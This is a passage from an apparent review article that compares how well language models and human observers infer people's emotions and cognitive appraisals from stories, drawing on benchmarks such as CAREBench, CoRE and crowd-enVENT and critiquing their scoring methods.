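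The answer key probably accounts for much of the rest. Gandhi and colleagues scored the models against majority answers, while Yeo and Jaidka kept a theory-based key, although they acknowledge that its labels are not universal truths. A model that gives the majority answer loses marks under a theory-based key when the majority disagrees with the theory.

The models differ too. Gandhi and colleagues tested three of the strongest models of 2024, while three of Yeo and Jaidka's four were small enough to run on one graphics card. This probably matters, since small models do much worse on EmoBench, but o3-mini's score suggests it is not the main explanation. The tasks also differ. Amy's emotion depends on one goal and one belief, while John's may depend on money, fairness, blame and a broken promise, which can suggest different emotions at once.

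### Newer models

Nobody appears to have rerun either test on the models of 2026. The closest recent work covers only forward inference. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* includes an emotion prediction task that describes a situation without stating the emotion. In one item, Mike accidentally shows a home video of ten-year-old Lucy performing a "princess show" in a bedsheet, and it plays on a large screen. The model has to choose from 62 emotion categories, some of them mixtures, and only an exact match counts. GPT-5 scored 55% in English, but this is not comparable with the scores in either earlier study because picking from four or six options is much easier.

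*Appraisal Theory-Informed Emotion Prediction* (2026) examined which appraisal cues help models predict emotions and found that information about what a person expected helped most. When the only cue was that an expectation had been violated, models tended to attribute the wrong emotion. This resembles the way some models predicted anger whenever a vignette mentioned unfairness, and it suggests that models may indeed react too strongly to single cues, although Yeo and Jaidka's test could not establish this. The models also tended to predict that a person's emotion would stay the same when it had changed.

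## Can models identify the appraisals behind an emotion?

A reader can often tell that someone is angry without knowing whom they blame. Most of the tests described so far score only the emotion, so a model can do well on them without inferring how the person saw the event. Other researchers have asked models for the appraisals, such as how much control someone felt they had or whom they held responsible. The best models come about as close to a person's own ratings as human observers do, but observers are often inaccurate themselves. Several models also name emotions accurately while misjudging the appraisals that should produce them.

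### Early tests

Zhan, Ong and Li (2023), in *Evaluating Subjective Cognitive Appraisals of Emotions from Large Language Models*, used 241 posts from a Reddit support forum for COVID-19 and a condensed list of 24 appraisal dimensions from the review by Yeo and Ong. Two trained linguistics students rated how the writer of each post saw the situation on each dimension, from 1 to 9, and wrote a short reason for every rating. They could also answer "not mentioned". Each post took about half an hour.

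In one post, the writer has heard that vaccinated people with mild infections still develop long COVID, and fears that the pandemic will never end. The ratings for responsibility were 1 for the writer, 2 for other people and 9 for circumstances beyond anyone's control. A writer who blames nobody is more likely to be sad than angry, which fits the emotion readers saw in the post.

Zhan and colleagues dropped three dimensions, including fairness, because the posts rarely mentioned them. On the other 21, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) differed from the students' ratings by an average of 1.69 points. This was about as much as the two students differed from each other, which was 1.73 points on the 40 posts they both rated. ChatGPT did less well at ranking the posts. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two raters put the posts in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated, was 0.39 for ChatGPT and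 0.50 between the students.

The two measures can rank models differently. Alpaca 7B, a small open model, had a lower average error than Flan-T5, another open model (2.35 points against 3.27), but its ratings correlated less with the students' (0.08 against 0.23). On some dimensions, Alpaca gave every post the same rating. Giving the same rating every time can still produce a low error when the students' ratings hardly vary, and on several dimensions they hardly did, because every post was about the pandemic.

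Crowd workers also scored the written reasons on scales from 0 to 1. They gave ChatGPT's reasons 0.84 for factual accuracy and 0.85 for usefulness, and the students' reasons 0.73 and 0.72. But Zhan and colleagues included only cases in which ChatGPT and two other models had come within a point of a student's rating, so the comparison shows how well ChatGPT explains a roughly correct rating. ChatGPT's reasons were also twice as long as the students'. And because the students rated the posts as readers, even perfect agreement with their ratings would show only that a model rates the posts as two linguistics students did.

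Two other studies tested OpenAI's models. In *Investigating Large Language Models' Perception of Emotion Using Appraisal Theory*, Yongsatianchot, Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella (2023) gave three of them a clinical questionnaire about stressful stories that unfold over time. The models' answers changed over the course of a story much as people's do, but did not differ between controllable and uncontrollable situations in the way that theory and human data predict. In *Is GPT a Computational Model of Emotion?*, Tak and Gratch (2023) examined how well GPT models could predict the appraisals and emotions that go with emotionally charged events.

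### Which appraisals set one emotion apart from another?

In *Too Categorical to be Human*, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) worked in the opposite direction, giving models the emotion and asking for the appraisals. The paper, which introduces a benchmark called CoRE (Cognitive Representations of Emotions), began as *Do Machines Think Emotionally?*, with 308 scenarios, and examined which appraisal dimensions models rely on. A later version described the models' reasoning as "fragile" in its title. The current version, from October 2026, drops that word, cuts the scenarios to 270 and adds human ratings. Without such ratings, as Sun and colleagues pointed out about datasets of this kind, researchers can check answers about invented scenarios only against theory.

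Each scenario opens with "Imagine that you recently..." and ends by naming one of 15 emotions, such as guilt, pride or boredom. Participants rate 17 appraisal dimensions from 1 to 11, for example how much someone else controlled the situation. The questions come from a 1985 study by Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth. Bhattacharyya and colleagues recruited 72 people in the US, kept the 41 who passed their quality checks, and averaged the ratings for each scenario. Eight models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered the same questions.

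The 17 ratings make each scenario a point in a 17-dimensional space, and each emotion a cluster of 14 to 25 points. All eight models' ratings formed tighter clusters, spaced further apart, than people's ratings did. The two newest models from OpenAI and Google had the tightest and most widely separated clusters. The table shows three other ways in which models separated emotions more cleanly than people did.

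| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| How well a simple classifier can identify the emotion from the 17 ratings (macro F1) | 0.26 | 0.63–0.80 |
| How often a classifier can tell two emotions apart (chance is 50%) | 76% | 94–97% |
| Effective number of appraisal dimensions that separate a pair of emotions | 9.1 | 2.8–4.0 |

The last row gives the most direct answer to the paper's original question. Models distinguish one emotion from another by three or four appraisals, while people's ratings differ on about nine. In an invented example, one person feels guilty about forgetting a friend's birthday and another about refusing to lend a relative money. The first might rate their own responsibility at 10, and the second at 5 because they felt they had no choice. A model that relies on the usual link between guilt and responsibility would give a high rating both times.

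When asked to rank the appraisals that separate two emotions, models gave rankings that correlated with their own ratings at up to 0.55, compared with 0.06 for people. This consistency is a mixed sign, because it suggests that models know the typical appraisals for each emotion but adjust them too little to the case at hand.

Some of the contrast probably comes from how the researchers combined the human ratings. A different handful of people, fewer than four on average, rated each scenario. People have stable rating habits (a person's departures from the others in one half of their scenarios correlated at 0.66 with those in the other half), so part of the spread within an emotion reflects who happened to rate which scenario. Each model, by contrast, rated all 270 scenarios. Bhattacharyya and colleagues report that their results hold up under controls for sampling noise, so the direction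 of the difference is probably right, but the gap between 0.26 and 0.63 or more may overstate its size.

Naming the emotion in the question could also have prompted textbook answers from the models. When the researchers removed the emotion's name, the clusters for each emotion became somewhat looser, but every model still separated the emotions more sharply than people did. One situation can fit several emotions, and models named an emotion other than the intended one for 47% of the scenarios. Giving the models nationality-based personas made almost no difference to how sharply they separated emotions.

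### How CAREBench follows the steps from story to emotion

The stories in CAREBench are real, and the appraisals come from the people who lived through them. Sun and colleagues collected four things from each of their 1,000 writers, in this order:

1. **A story.** A chatbot asked what happened, what the writer wanted, how it left them feeling and whether anything else mattered. GPT-4o then assembled the answers into a short narrative, mostly in the writer's own words, and the writer corrected it.
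2. **Written reasoning.** The writer answered one open question on each of the five core dimensions. For control, the question was "Did you feel like you were in control? Why?" For accountability, it was who or what they felt was most responsible.
3. **Ratings.** The writer rated the 22 statements from 1 to 5, each a more specific version of a core dimension.
4. **Emotions.** The writer rated how positive and how negative they felt, and then selected emotions.

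For each of 500 stories, five observers completed the last three steps on the writer's behalf. The models did the same, completing each step separately.

The written reasoning is the main novelty. A rating records only the result of an appraisal, and Sun and colleagues wanted to capture the beliefs and wishes behind it. In one story, a Michigan basketball fan watches his team lose a game he has bet on. He might rate his control as 1, but his written answer adds that he was just watching from home.

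Two of the six models were commercial, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and newer models have since overtaken both. The open models Qwen 3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B are much smaller. PsyLLM had extra training on artificial counselling conversations, and EmoLLaMA had extra training on emotion analysis. The researchers turned off step-by-step "thinking" because it had not helped noticeably in a pilot.

The table compares each answer with the writer's own. Lower is better for errors, which are normalised RMSE, and higher is better in all other rows.

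| Step | Observers | Claude | GPT-5.2 | Qwen | Llama | PsyLLM | EmoLLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning: judged consistent with the writer's | 45% | 57% | 57% | 48% | 50% | 48% | 50% |
| Reasoning: chosen as the closest match | 15% | 15% | 12% | 8% | 10% | 9% | 13% |
| 22 appraisal ratings: error | 0.389 | 0.357 | 0.365 | 0.430 | 0.395 | 0.349 | 0.443 |
| Positive intensity: error | 0.259 | 0.213 | 0.210 | 0.222 | 0.246 | 0.239 | 0.254 |
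| Positive emotions: example F1 | 0.615 | 0.490 | 0.556 | 0.513 | 0.450 | 0.441 | 0.224 |
| Positive emotions: micro F1 | 0.525 | 0.535 | 0.517 | 0.509 | 0.463 | 0.451 | 0.383 |
| Positive emotions: macro F1 | 0.470 | 0.499 | 0.475 | 0.466 | 0.403 | 0.394 | 0.322 |
| Negative intensity: error | 0.324 | 0.237 | 0.251 | 0.251 | 0.251 | 0.284 | 0.274 |
| Negative emotions: example F1 | 0.564 | 0.639 | 0.630 | 0.617 | 0.601 | 0.593 | 0.532 |
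| Negative emotions: micro F1 | 0.543 | 0.621 | 0.614 | 0.607 | 0.578 | 0.570 | 0.522 |
| Negative emotions: macro F1 | 0.449 | 0.513 | 0.500 | 0.511 | 0.458 | 0.464 | 0.345 |

The observers' figures come only from the 500 stories they read, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between people and models mean little.

### Written reasoning

Sun and colleagues conclude that models fall short of people at appraisal reasoning, but their evidence is mixed. Most models scored slightly below the observers on automatic measures of text similarity. Human judges, who compared answers for 100 stories, found that the models' reasoning was consistent with the writer's more often than the observers' was, on all five dimensions. But when the judges had to pick the single closest answer, they chose the observers' slightly more often than any one model's. They agreed on that pick only 22% of the time, compared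 with 12.5% expected by chance, so their picks are weak evidence either way.

The printed examples are more informative. In one, the mother of the writer's friend dies at 96, and the friend, who has flu, does not want visitors. The writer says the situation neither helped nor hurt. An observer makes the obvious guess that it hurt, because someone the writer knew had died. Claude picks up the writer's calm tone and replies that it "didn't really hurt me personally", which is closer to the writer's own answer.

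In another story, a man takes his wife to a doctor about a pain she has had since a difficult birth six years earlier. They both cry as they go over it, but finally get a promising diagnosis. The man writes that things went pretty much as expected. Claude, answering for him, says that the tears "caught me off guard". Nothing in the story supports this, and the answer makes the event sound more surprising than it was to him.

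### Is a lower error than people's a good result?

Claude beat the observers on 20 of the 22 appraisal ratings, and PsyLLM did even better than Claude on average. Converted to points on the 1–5 scale with the usual normalisation, the observers' error is about 1.56, Claude's 1.43 and PsyLLM's 1.40. These errors are large for a scale that spans only four points, and the models' lead over the observers is less than a fifth of a point.

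A respondent who ignored the story and always answered "neither agree nor disagree" would have an error of 1.41 points, or 0.354 of the scale's range, if writers used all five points equally often. That would beat the observers and match Claude. The real ratings are less evenly spread. Sun and colleagues describe most of the 22 as relatively balanced and a few as heavily skewed, and the middle answer would do much worse if writers mostly chose 1s and 5s. RMSE squares each error, so observers who choose a 1 or a 5 are penalized heavily when they are wrong. The results therefore leave open how much of the models' lead comes from reading the writer better and how much from avoiding extreme answers.

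The comparison is less ambiguous on some statements. The middle answer is never more than two points off, so its error cannot exceed 0.5. Claude's error on "This situation relates to my goals and plans" is 0.500. Qwen's error is above 0.5 on five statements, including "Someone else is responsible for this situation" (0.549), so always choosing the middle answer would have been more accurate than Qwen on those five.

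The next table groups the errors by core dimension, using the average over the statements in each group.

| Core dimension | Observers | Claude | GPT-5.2 | PsyLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Certainty | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Congruence | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Control | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Accountability | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.36 |

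Sun and colleagues find that models struggle most with accountability, control and certainty, and do relatively well on relevance. They compare this with research showing that children understand relevance and congruence before control and accountability, and suggest that models may not yet have all the abilities needed to tell similar emotions apart. But the adult observers in the table show the same pattern. A simpler explanation is that stories usually reveal whether an event was good or bad for the writer, but often leave out whether the writer felt in control of it. That would make control harder for both adults and models to judge, however mature their understanding.

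### Why the models look weak on positive emotions

Whether models are worse than people at positive emotions depends on how the F1 scores are averaged. Claude's example F1 for these emotions is 0.490, far below the observers' 0.615, but its micro F1 (0.535 against 0.525) and macro F1 (0.499 against 0.470) are level with theirs or slightly higher. GPT-5.2 also scores below the observers on example F1 and about the same on the other two.

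A likely reason is that 544 of the 1,000 writers reported no positive emotion. Under a common scoring rule, a respondent who also lists none for such a story gets full marks, and one who lists any gets zero. In an invented set of ten stories, the writers report four positive emotions in each of five stories and none in the other five. One respondent finds two of the four emotions in each of the first five stories and lists nothing for the rest. Another finds three of the four but lists one wrong emotion for each of the other stories. The first respondent scores higher, despite finding fewer of the reported emotions.

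| | Example F1 | Micro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finds two of four, adds nothing | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Finds three of four, adds one wrong emotion to each negative story | 0.43 | 0.75 |

Claude behaves somewhat like the second respondent. Its precision and recall for each emotion imply that it named sympathy 2.8 times as often as the writers did and love 1.7 times as often. The ratios for the observers were 1.3 and 1.0. Models also missed some positive emotions that writers reported, especially hope. Claude found 43% of the cases of hope and GPT-5.2 found 32%, while the observers found 60%.

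The weakness on example F1 is therefore real but narrower than a general weakness with positive emotions. Models tend to infer warmth from painful events when the writer reported none. For example, if someone tells a chatbot about a sick friend, it may overestimate how much love they feel.

### What happens when the model also reads the reasoning

If emotions follow from appraisals, a model that knows how the writer appraised the event should better predict the writer's ratings and emotions. Sun and colleagues tested this by adding text to the story. In one condition, they added the writer's own answers to the five open questions. In another, they added answers the model had written earlier from the story alone. The table gives the change from the story-only results. A negative change is an improvement for error but a decline for F1.

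| Model | Appraisal error, with the writer's reasoning | Appraisal error, with the model's own reasoning | Negative example F1, with the writer's reasoning | Negative example F1, with the model's own reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | −0.019 | +0.017 | −0.009 | −0.055 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.022 | +0.011 | −0.003 | −0.103 |
| Qwen | −0.036 | +0.020 | −0.010 | −0.048 |
| Llama | −0.052 | −0.033 | +0.005 | −0.073 |
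| PsyLLM | −0.002 | +0.022 | −0.029 | −0.039 |
| EmoLLaMA | −0.009 | +0.001 | +0.009 | −0.017 |

Reading the writer's reasoning lowered every model's error on the appraisal ratings, though the change was negligible for PsyLLM. The gains were smaller than one might expect, with Claude's error falling from about 1.43 points to 1.35 even though it had read the writer's explanation of all five core dimensions. Much of the remaining error probably has little to do with understanding, because two people who feel equally powerless may circle a 1 and a 2, and a model can't tell from the text who chose which.

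Sun and colleagues also tested the four open models by adding the reasoning for one dimension at a time. In most models, reasoning about accountability, control or certainty consistently improved ratings of that dimension, while reasoning about relevance or congruence helped less. This supports the idea that stories leave out the appraisals that models find hard.

Giving models the writer's reasoning barely changed example F1 for negative emotions. It raised micro and macro F1 for most models because they found more of the emotions that writers had reported, but they also added more wrong ones. Giving the models the writer's 22 ratings helped more with estimating how strongly the writer felt. For instance, Claude's error on positive intensity fell from 0.213 to 0.166.

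An account of the writer's appraisals adds little when the task is to name the writer's emotions, partly because the writer has often named them in the story. The chatbot asked every writer how the situation had left them feeling, and all five stories printed in the paper include the answer. The Michigan fan "felt upset and frustrated", and a parent whose flight to Disneyland Paris was cancelled felt "very, very angry and heartbroken". Choosing emotion labels for these stories is partly emotion recognition. The appraisal ratings are a better test of inference, since few writers say outright how much control they had.

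The models' own reasoning mostly made their results worse. It raised the appraisal error for every model except Llama and lowered example F1 for negative emotions in all six. GPT-5.2's F1 fell from 0.630 to about 0.527, below the observers' 0.564. Sun and colleagues noticed that models describe feelings in exaggerated language, which may then lead to errors. The Michigan fan wrote only that he had no control because he was watching from home, but Claude described him as feeling "completely powerless and frustrated".

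Such errors were damaging in this set-up because the models treated the added text as part of the writer's story, and nothing indicated that it might be wrong. In ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, by contrast, a model can in principle reconsider what it has just written. Still, the result fits the earlier pattern, in which writing out the reasoning helped models solve logic puzzles such as Amy's choice of college but did little to help them choose between similar emotions.

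### Swapping one person's reasoning for another's

The last intervention tests whether a model's answers change with the appraisals it reads. Sun and colleagues selected cases where the writer and an observer had rated the same statement on opposite sides of the midpoint. They gave the model the story with the writer's reasoning, then with the observer's, and measured how its answer changed.

In an invented example, a woman who lost her job writes that she could have prevented it and rates her control at 4. An observer writes that the company had already decided and rates her control at 2. A model that uses the reasoning should lower its rating when the observer's text replaces hers. The researchers correlated the changes in the model's ratings with the differences between the people's ratings. A correlation near 1 means that the model's ratings changed in line with those differences, and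 one near 0 means that the changes had no consistent relation to them.

Claude, GPT-5.2 and Qwen showed moderate to strong correlations on most of the 22 ratings. Llama and PsyLLM responded more weakly, and EmoLLaMA hardly at all. After the swap, most models other than EmoLLaMA also changed their predictions of how positive or negative the writer felt, and reasoning about goal congruence had the strongest effect, as appraisal theory predicts. The swap affected models' choices of positive emotions less than their choices of negative ones.

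A model that responds to the swapped text has shown fairly little, because the text comes close to stating the answer. If it raises its rating for control after reading "I could have prevented it", it has understood the sentence, but it may not be able to reach the same appraisal from the story alone. Sun and colleagues also say that the experiment does not prove that models reason causally from appraisals to emotions. Failure is more informative, because a model whose answers stay the same when the appraisal reverses is probably inferring the emotion from something else.

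### Why the right emotion does not show that the appraisal was understood

The clearest cases are Llama and PsyLLM, which named negative emotions better than the observers did (example F1 scores of 0.601 and 0.593, against 0.564), although their answers followed the swapped appraisals only weakly. EmoLLaMA barely responded to the swaps but still scored 0.532. From the F1 scores alone, all three models would seem to read people's emotions about as well as a human observer does.

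Anger gives a more specific example, because appraisal theory ties it closely to blaming someone else. GPT-5.2 recognised anger slightly better than the observers did, with an F1 of 0.696 against 0.691. But its error on "Someone else is responsible for this situation" was 0.451, clearly worse than the observers' 0.402. Qwen was nearly as good at recognising anger (0.677), but it would have rated blame more accurately by always choosing the middle answer. These models can evidently recognise anger without accurately judging whether the writer blames someone else. Anger can be guessed from an event such as a cancelled family holiday, or read directly from a phrase such as "I was furious".

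Identifying the appraisal behind an emotion matters once someone acts on the answer. Suppose two people are angry about a cancelled flight, one at the airline and the other at a partner who insisted on the cheapest ticket. "You must be so angry" suits both, but advice on claiming compensation suits only the first.

This argument is limited because appraisal ratings are noisy. Noise alone would weaken the link between rating appraisals correctly and identifying the emotion correctly, even in a model that always reasoned through appraisals. The criticism also doesn't apply equally to all six models. Claude rated most appraisals at least as well as people did, named negative emotions better, and changed its answers in the right direction when the appraisals changed. These results are compatible with a real but imprecise grasp of how writers saw their situations.

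## Whose feelings do the models predict?

When a model names the emotion in someone's story, its answer could match what the writer felt, what one particular reader would say the writer felt, or what readers would say on average. In CAREBench, models came slightly closer than observers to the writers' ratings. That doesn't show which of the three the models predict, because a model that has learned only the average reader's response can still predict the writer's feelings better than individual readers do.

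### Writers and readers of the same events

The best data for separating what writers felt from what readers infer is crowd-enVENT, which has both the writers' own answers and those of five readers per text. The texts average only about 20 words. Like the writers, the readers chose from 12 emotions and "no emotion", and rated 21 appraisal statements from 1 to 5.

Troiano and colleagues found that a reader's emotion label matched the writer's 50% of the time, while two readers of the same text matched each other 52% of the time. Appraisal ratings differed by 1.57 points (RMSE) between a reader and the writer and by 1.48 between two readers. Readers agreed with one another slightly more than with the writer, but most of the disagreement comes from variation among individuals. Readers of the writer's gender or a similar age did hardly any better, and readers who had been through something similar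 were no closer to the writer's appraisals.

Sometimes all five readers made the same mistake. One writer put together a funeral service for an aunt and reported pride, but every reader chose sadness. Another gave "Breaking up with my partner" as an event that caused no particular emotion, and every reader chose sadness again. Other mismatches are mostly differences in word choice. For example, someone who had saved up to buy a horse reported joy, and the readers all chose pride.

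Observers can agree with each other much more often than they are right. Troiano and colleagues cite a study, described by the psychologist Paul Ekman in 1972, in which Japanese and American observers judged facial expressions. Observers within each group agreed at rates of 0.79 and 0.86, but their judgments matched what the people in the pictures had felt at rates of only 0.57 and 0.62. Guessing would give 0.50.

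### GPT-4 as an average reader

Tak and Gratch (2024), in *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective*, used crowd-enVENT to test whose view a model takes. GPT-4 was then among the strongest models available, so the result is now mainly of historical interest, but few studies have tested this so directly. The table shows agreement on some of the 21 appraisals, measured with Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The last row averages all 21.

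| Appraisal | Writer and readers' average | Writer and GPT-4 | Readers' average and GPT-4 | Readers with one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event was pleasant | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| My own behaviour caused it | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| I tried to shut it out of my mind | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| It required an immediate response | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| I expected to live easily with the consequences | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
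| Average of all 21 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.43 |

GPT-4's ratings agreed more with the readers' average than with the writer's on 20 of the 21 appraisals. Tak and Gratch conclude that GPT-4 had learned the viewpoint of a general observer.

Part of this pattern is statistical. The average of five readers' ratings contains less noise than one writer's rating, so almost any sensible rater will agree more with the average. The first two columns are more informative, and they show that GPT-4 was nearly as close to the writer as five pooled readers were. There is still some sign that GPT-4 and the readers share an observer's view. On whether the writer had tried to shut the event out, GPT-4 and the average reader agreed closely with each other, and much less with the writer.

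Tak and Gratch also gave GPT-4 the 200 invented stories from an earlier study that predicted emotions from people's appraisal ratings. Each story was written to convey one of 20 emotions. Nobody experienced the events in these stories, so GPT-4's answers can only be compared with observers' answers. GPT-4's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.95 for pleasantness and at 0.53 for whether the event had already happened, the weakest correlation among the ten ratings. A classifier identified the intended emotion 94.5% of the time from GPT-4's ten ratings, compared with 45.8% from people's. This gap is probably exaggerated, because GPT-4 rated each story eight times at its least random setting, so a classifier trained on some of those ratings could easily recognise the others.

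### Why an average answer comes closer to the writer

For ratings, a simple identity shows how much averaging helps:

(one reader's error)² = (error of the readers' average)² + (readers' spread around their average)²

If two readers typically differ by 1.48 points, five readers are spread around their own average by about 0.94. One reader's error is 1.57, so the error of the average should be roughly √(1.57² − 0.94²) ≈ 1.26. This is approximate because the published figures are averages over 21 appraisals. Averaging five readers' answers therefore reduces the error by about 0.3 points, although none of the readers has understood the writer any better.

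GPT-4's ratings of the same texts fall between these two figures. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings* (Ruder, Uusberg and Sirts, 2025) found that a single GPT-4 rating was closer to the writer's than a single human reader's was on nearly every appraisal, usually by about 0.1 points. On a sample of 108 texts, five runs of GPT-4 differed from one another by only 0.61 points, so running it again is more like asking the same reader twice than asking a second reader.

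Ruder and colleagues also report that a majority vote over five answers lowers the errors a lot, and that people then beat GPT-4 on nearly all appraisals. These figures are hard to interpret because they don't match earlier ones. For suddenness, Ruder and colleagues give the pooled human readers an error of 1.03, while Troiano and colleagues give 1.47 for a majority vote of the same readers, so the two papers must have calculated it differently.

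### Do models know where people disagree?

A model that predicts the average rating well may still fail to predict how much people's ratings vary. CAREBench, which has both writers' and observers' ratings of longer stories, can be used to test this.

Sun and colleagues found that observers differed from the writers in a few consistent ways. Observers tended to overrate how urgent an event was, named fewer emotions and rated negative emotions as slightly less intense. They chose "lonely", "panicked", "guilty" and "confused" relatively more often than the writers did. A model that exactly matched the average observer would make the same errors.

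Sun and colleagues had four open models rate the same stories repeatedly to test whether the models' ratings varied most on the appraisal dimensions where the five observers disagreed most. The overlap was close to chance when they compared the top three of the 22 dimensions. Only 12–17% of the dimensions where the models varied most were also those where the observers disagreed most, compared with 14% for random choice.

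Five ratings give a poor estimate of how much people disagree, so the test is harder than it looks. If ratings follow a bell curve, the standard error of a variance estimated from five of them is about 70% of the true variance. Even perfect predictions of the true level of disagreement would miss many of the top three. Still, good predictions should have beaten chance by more than this.

The researchers also added information to the prompt. One version gave the model a persona, a short biography based on an annotator's demographic details and personality scores. Another gave it people's written reasoning about the five core dimensions. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had already tried similar profiles on crowd-enVENT in *Modeling Subjectivity in Cognitive Appraisal with Language Models*. The table shows both teams' results together because the teams overlap and use the same measure, the Wasserstein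 distance between the model's spread of ratings and people's. A lower distance means a closer match.

| Model | Data | Story only | With a persona | With people's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | CAREBench | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CAREBench | 0.98 | 1.09 | 0.84 |
| PsyLLM | CAREBench | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| EmoLLaMA | CAREBench | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | crowd-enVENT | 1.08 | 0.96 | – |
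| Llama 3.1 8B | crowd-enVENT | 1.09 | 1.09 | – |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that personal profiles are critical for modelling subjectivity, while Sun and colleagues call their effect unstable. Their results differ less than their conclusions, since in both studies a persona helped Qwen but not Llama. A description of someone's age, background and personality seems to help a model little in predicting how that person will judge a particular event.

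People's written reasoning helped more consistently, but it comes close to stating the ratings.

Zhou and colleagues find that models predict the average of readers' ratings adequately but their spread poorly. On crowd-enVENT, a baseline that always gives the most common rating missed the amount of disagreement by 0.88 (measured as variance), presumably because it predicts none. Qwen 2.5 72B, the best model, missed by 0.74 and the others by about 0.82, so the models captured only a small part of the variation among readers. Some of that part may be randomness that the researchers tuned, since they chose the sampling temperature (the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary) that brought the ratings closest to people's.

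Gandhi and colleagues conclude, more favourably, that models can represent the full distribution of human responses. They collected repeated answers from three models, and on every kind of question the distribution of those answers matched people's answers more closely than an even spread across the options did. The models did best on outcomes, then emotions, and were least consistent on appraisals.

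The even spread is an easy baseline to beat, though. In the stories about goals and control, an average of 92% of people agree on one of two outcomes. At that level of agreement, an even split is 0.42 away from people's answers, while a model that always gives the majority answer is only 0.08 away. On the emotion questions, agreement averages 64%. If the other answers divide equally among the three remaining options and all emotion words are equally far apart, the even spread is 0.39 away and the majority-answer model is 0.36 away. A model could therefore beat the even spread in both cases by always giving the usual answer, even if it had little ability to predict who would disagree.

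### Which people supply the average?

Most of the human answers come from English speakers. Troiano and colleagues accepted only native English speakers who were nationals of the US, the UK, Australia, New Zealand, Canada or Ireland. CAREBench's participants were English speakers in the US and the UK, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that Anglo-American culture has shaped both the appraisals and the emotion vocabulary. Gandhi and colleagues' participants were also native English speakers. EmoBench has English and Chinese versions, but these still leave out most of the world's cultures.

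Even within crowd-enVENT, there are hints of cultural differences. Zhou and colleagues report, for example, that ratings of how much attention an event demanded varied more among African participants than among those from Oceania. But about 80% of the readers identified as European or North American, so the other groups must be small. Troiano and colleagues found no substantial difference in agreement when they compared people of the same ethnicity.

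Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested cultural norms more directly in *Expressing Social Emotions*. The human data came from 598 European Americans and Latin Americans, who rated 12 emotions in four everyday situations. Latin Americans expressed socially "engaging" emotions, such as friendliness and guilt, more strongly than "disengaging" ones, such as pride and anger. European Americans showed the reverse.

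The researchers assigned personas from the US, Mexico and Chile to six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, and collected 190 answers to each question. All six rated engaging emotions higher for every persona, so they were wrong about European Americans, the group that presumably dominates their training data. Prompting the Latin American personas in English instead of Spanish brought all six closer to the human results. The answers were so uniform that the original study's statistical test did not work on them, and raising the temperature had a limited effect.

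This study tests which emotions a model expresses when playing a role, so it is only indirect evidence of how well the model infers emotions. People can feel proud without showing it, so a model could be wrong about how openly people show pride but right about when they feel it. Expression norms matter most for backward inference. For example, an observer who believes that European Americans seldom show pride will read too much into it when one does. To infer a feeling from an event alone, a model needs to know how people in the person's culture appraise the event, which this study did not measure.

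Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe CULEMO, a benchmark that compares the emotions models predict with the labels people choose in different cultures. They write that, across this and related work, models consistently match the interpretations of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies best. If so, the average that models have learned describes people elsewhere less accurately, and English-language benchmarks will not show by how much.

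### Is the average answer a mistake?

When a text leaves the feeling open, the average is the best guess. The writer who felt nothing in particular about a breakup had said too little for any reader to do better. Ruder and colleagues found that both GPT-4 and people rated longer descriptions more accurately, as one would expect if missing information causes much of the error.

But the relevant average here is that of people who went through the event, and observers only approximate it. Troiano and colleagues trained a small language model on 4,860 other descriptions, labelled with the emotions their writers had reported. It identified the writer's emotion slightly better than the pooled readers did (a macro F1 of 0.59 against 0.56), with the biggest gains on "trust" and "no emotion". Readers who chose "trust" were nearly always right, but they missed almost two-thirds of the cases. The model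 may have learned that these answers are common in crowd-enVENT, because the researchers had collected equal numbers of texts for most emotions. Still, it is legitimate to consider how often people report a feeling when guessing it, and readers who rely only on intuition can all misjudge that frequency in the same way.

The average reader's judgment is a worse answer when most readers overlook a clue in the text. The person who organised the aunt's funeral wrote "I put together a funeral service", which describes an accomplishment as well as a loss. All five readers responded to the funeral and missed the writer's pride, so a model that predicted the typical reader perfectly would miss it too.

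Whose feelings a model should predict depends on its use. Tak and Gratch suggest that a model for storytelling should follow general social perceptions, while one for personal therapy has to follow the individual's actual feelings. They argue that the average observer's perception is a reasonable standard when nothing is known about the individual, but warn that it can over-generalise and perpetuate biases in how people perceive one another.

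The models' poor prediction of how much people disagree is a more serious weakness than their closeness to the average. "Sad" is a good guess for a five-word account of a breakup. But if a model cannot tell that people's feelings vary more after a breakup than after the death of a child, it also cannot tell when its guess needs checking.

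## Are models reasoning about the person or matching patterns?

A model can arrive at the right emotion for a story in at least three ways. It can recall the answer, if the question and its answer were in its training data. It can use association, having learned from many texts that events of this kind usually go with a certain feeling. Or it can reason, working out what the event means to this particular person. People who say that models only match patterns may mean either recall or association.

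All three can produce the same test score, but they predict different results when researchers alter the questions or look inside the model.

| What researchers do | Recall predicts | Association predicts | Reasoning predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the question | Score drops | Score roughly holds | Score holds |
| Add facts that have nothing to do with the character | Score holds while the question is still recognisable | Answers drift towards the added facts | Score holds |
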